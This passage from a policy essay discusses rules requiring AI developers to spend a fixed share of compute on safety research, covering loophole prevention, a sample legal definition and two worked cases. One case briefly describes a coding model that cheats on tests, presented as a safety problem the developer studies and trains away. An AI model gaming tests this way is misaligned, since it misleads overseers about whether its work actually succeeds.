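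Vague rules can favor powerful companies, because those companies can negotiate what the words mean. The AI Futures Project argues that compute limits apply equally to all frontier companies, so a government would find it hard to use them to punish a company it disliked. Risk assessments depend more on judgment, which makes bias harder to prove.

Large developers would still be better at finding gaps. Tax regulations deal with one gap by letting the IRS recalculate a group's credit if its members use different tax years to manipulate the timing of research. A floor could let the regulator ignore any arrangement whose main purpose is to lower the requirement. This would make the rule less predictable, so it should be a last resort. A developer that relied on bad advice should have to make up the missing safety research, even if it owes no penalty.

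### A sample definition and two hard cases

A definition with the double test and the most important clauses could read as follows:

> A developer must devote at least 10% of its research compute and 5% of its total compute to safety research each calendar year. Total compute is every chip-hour that the developer and companies under common control use for foundation models, except for routine safety monitoring. It also includes every chip-hour that others use to serve the developer's models or do research it orders. Research compute is total compute minus chip-hours that records show ran finished models for unrelated customers. Safety research is research whose main purpose is to understand or reduce dangers from AI models. Each job has one category, which the developer records before the job starts and can change only with the regulator's approval. Unrecorded chip-hours count as research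 compute and never as safety research.

The example developer uses 19 units for safety monitors and misuse filters, which the definition exempts. Its total counted compute is therefore 981 units and its research compute is 581, so it must devote 58.1 units to safety research.

Suppose an outside firm buys access to the developer's finished model, uses 50 units of compute to run research agents, and delivers the results under a contract with the developer. The second sentence includes this work as research the developer ordered, but the third removes it from research compute because a finished model ran for an unrelated customer. The developer would save 5 units. Ending the third sentence with "for unrelated customers' own purposes" fixes this. If the firm started without an order, hoping to sell the results to the developer, the definition would still miss the work. Replacing "orders" with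 "orders or receives before the public does" would cover both situations.

The second case is a project that makes a model both safer and more useful. The developer spends 20 units studying why its coding model cheats on tests and training it to stop. Cheating is a safety problem, but customers also want code that works. If the project is a single job, the definition counts either all 20 units or none, and "main purpose" doesn't determine which. If the developer runs it as two jobs, there is a good case for counting the 5 units spent finding out why the model cheats as safety research, and a much weaker case for counting the 15 spent training the commercial model. All 20 units stay in research compute either way, so their classification affects how much safety research the developer is credited with but not how much it must do.
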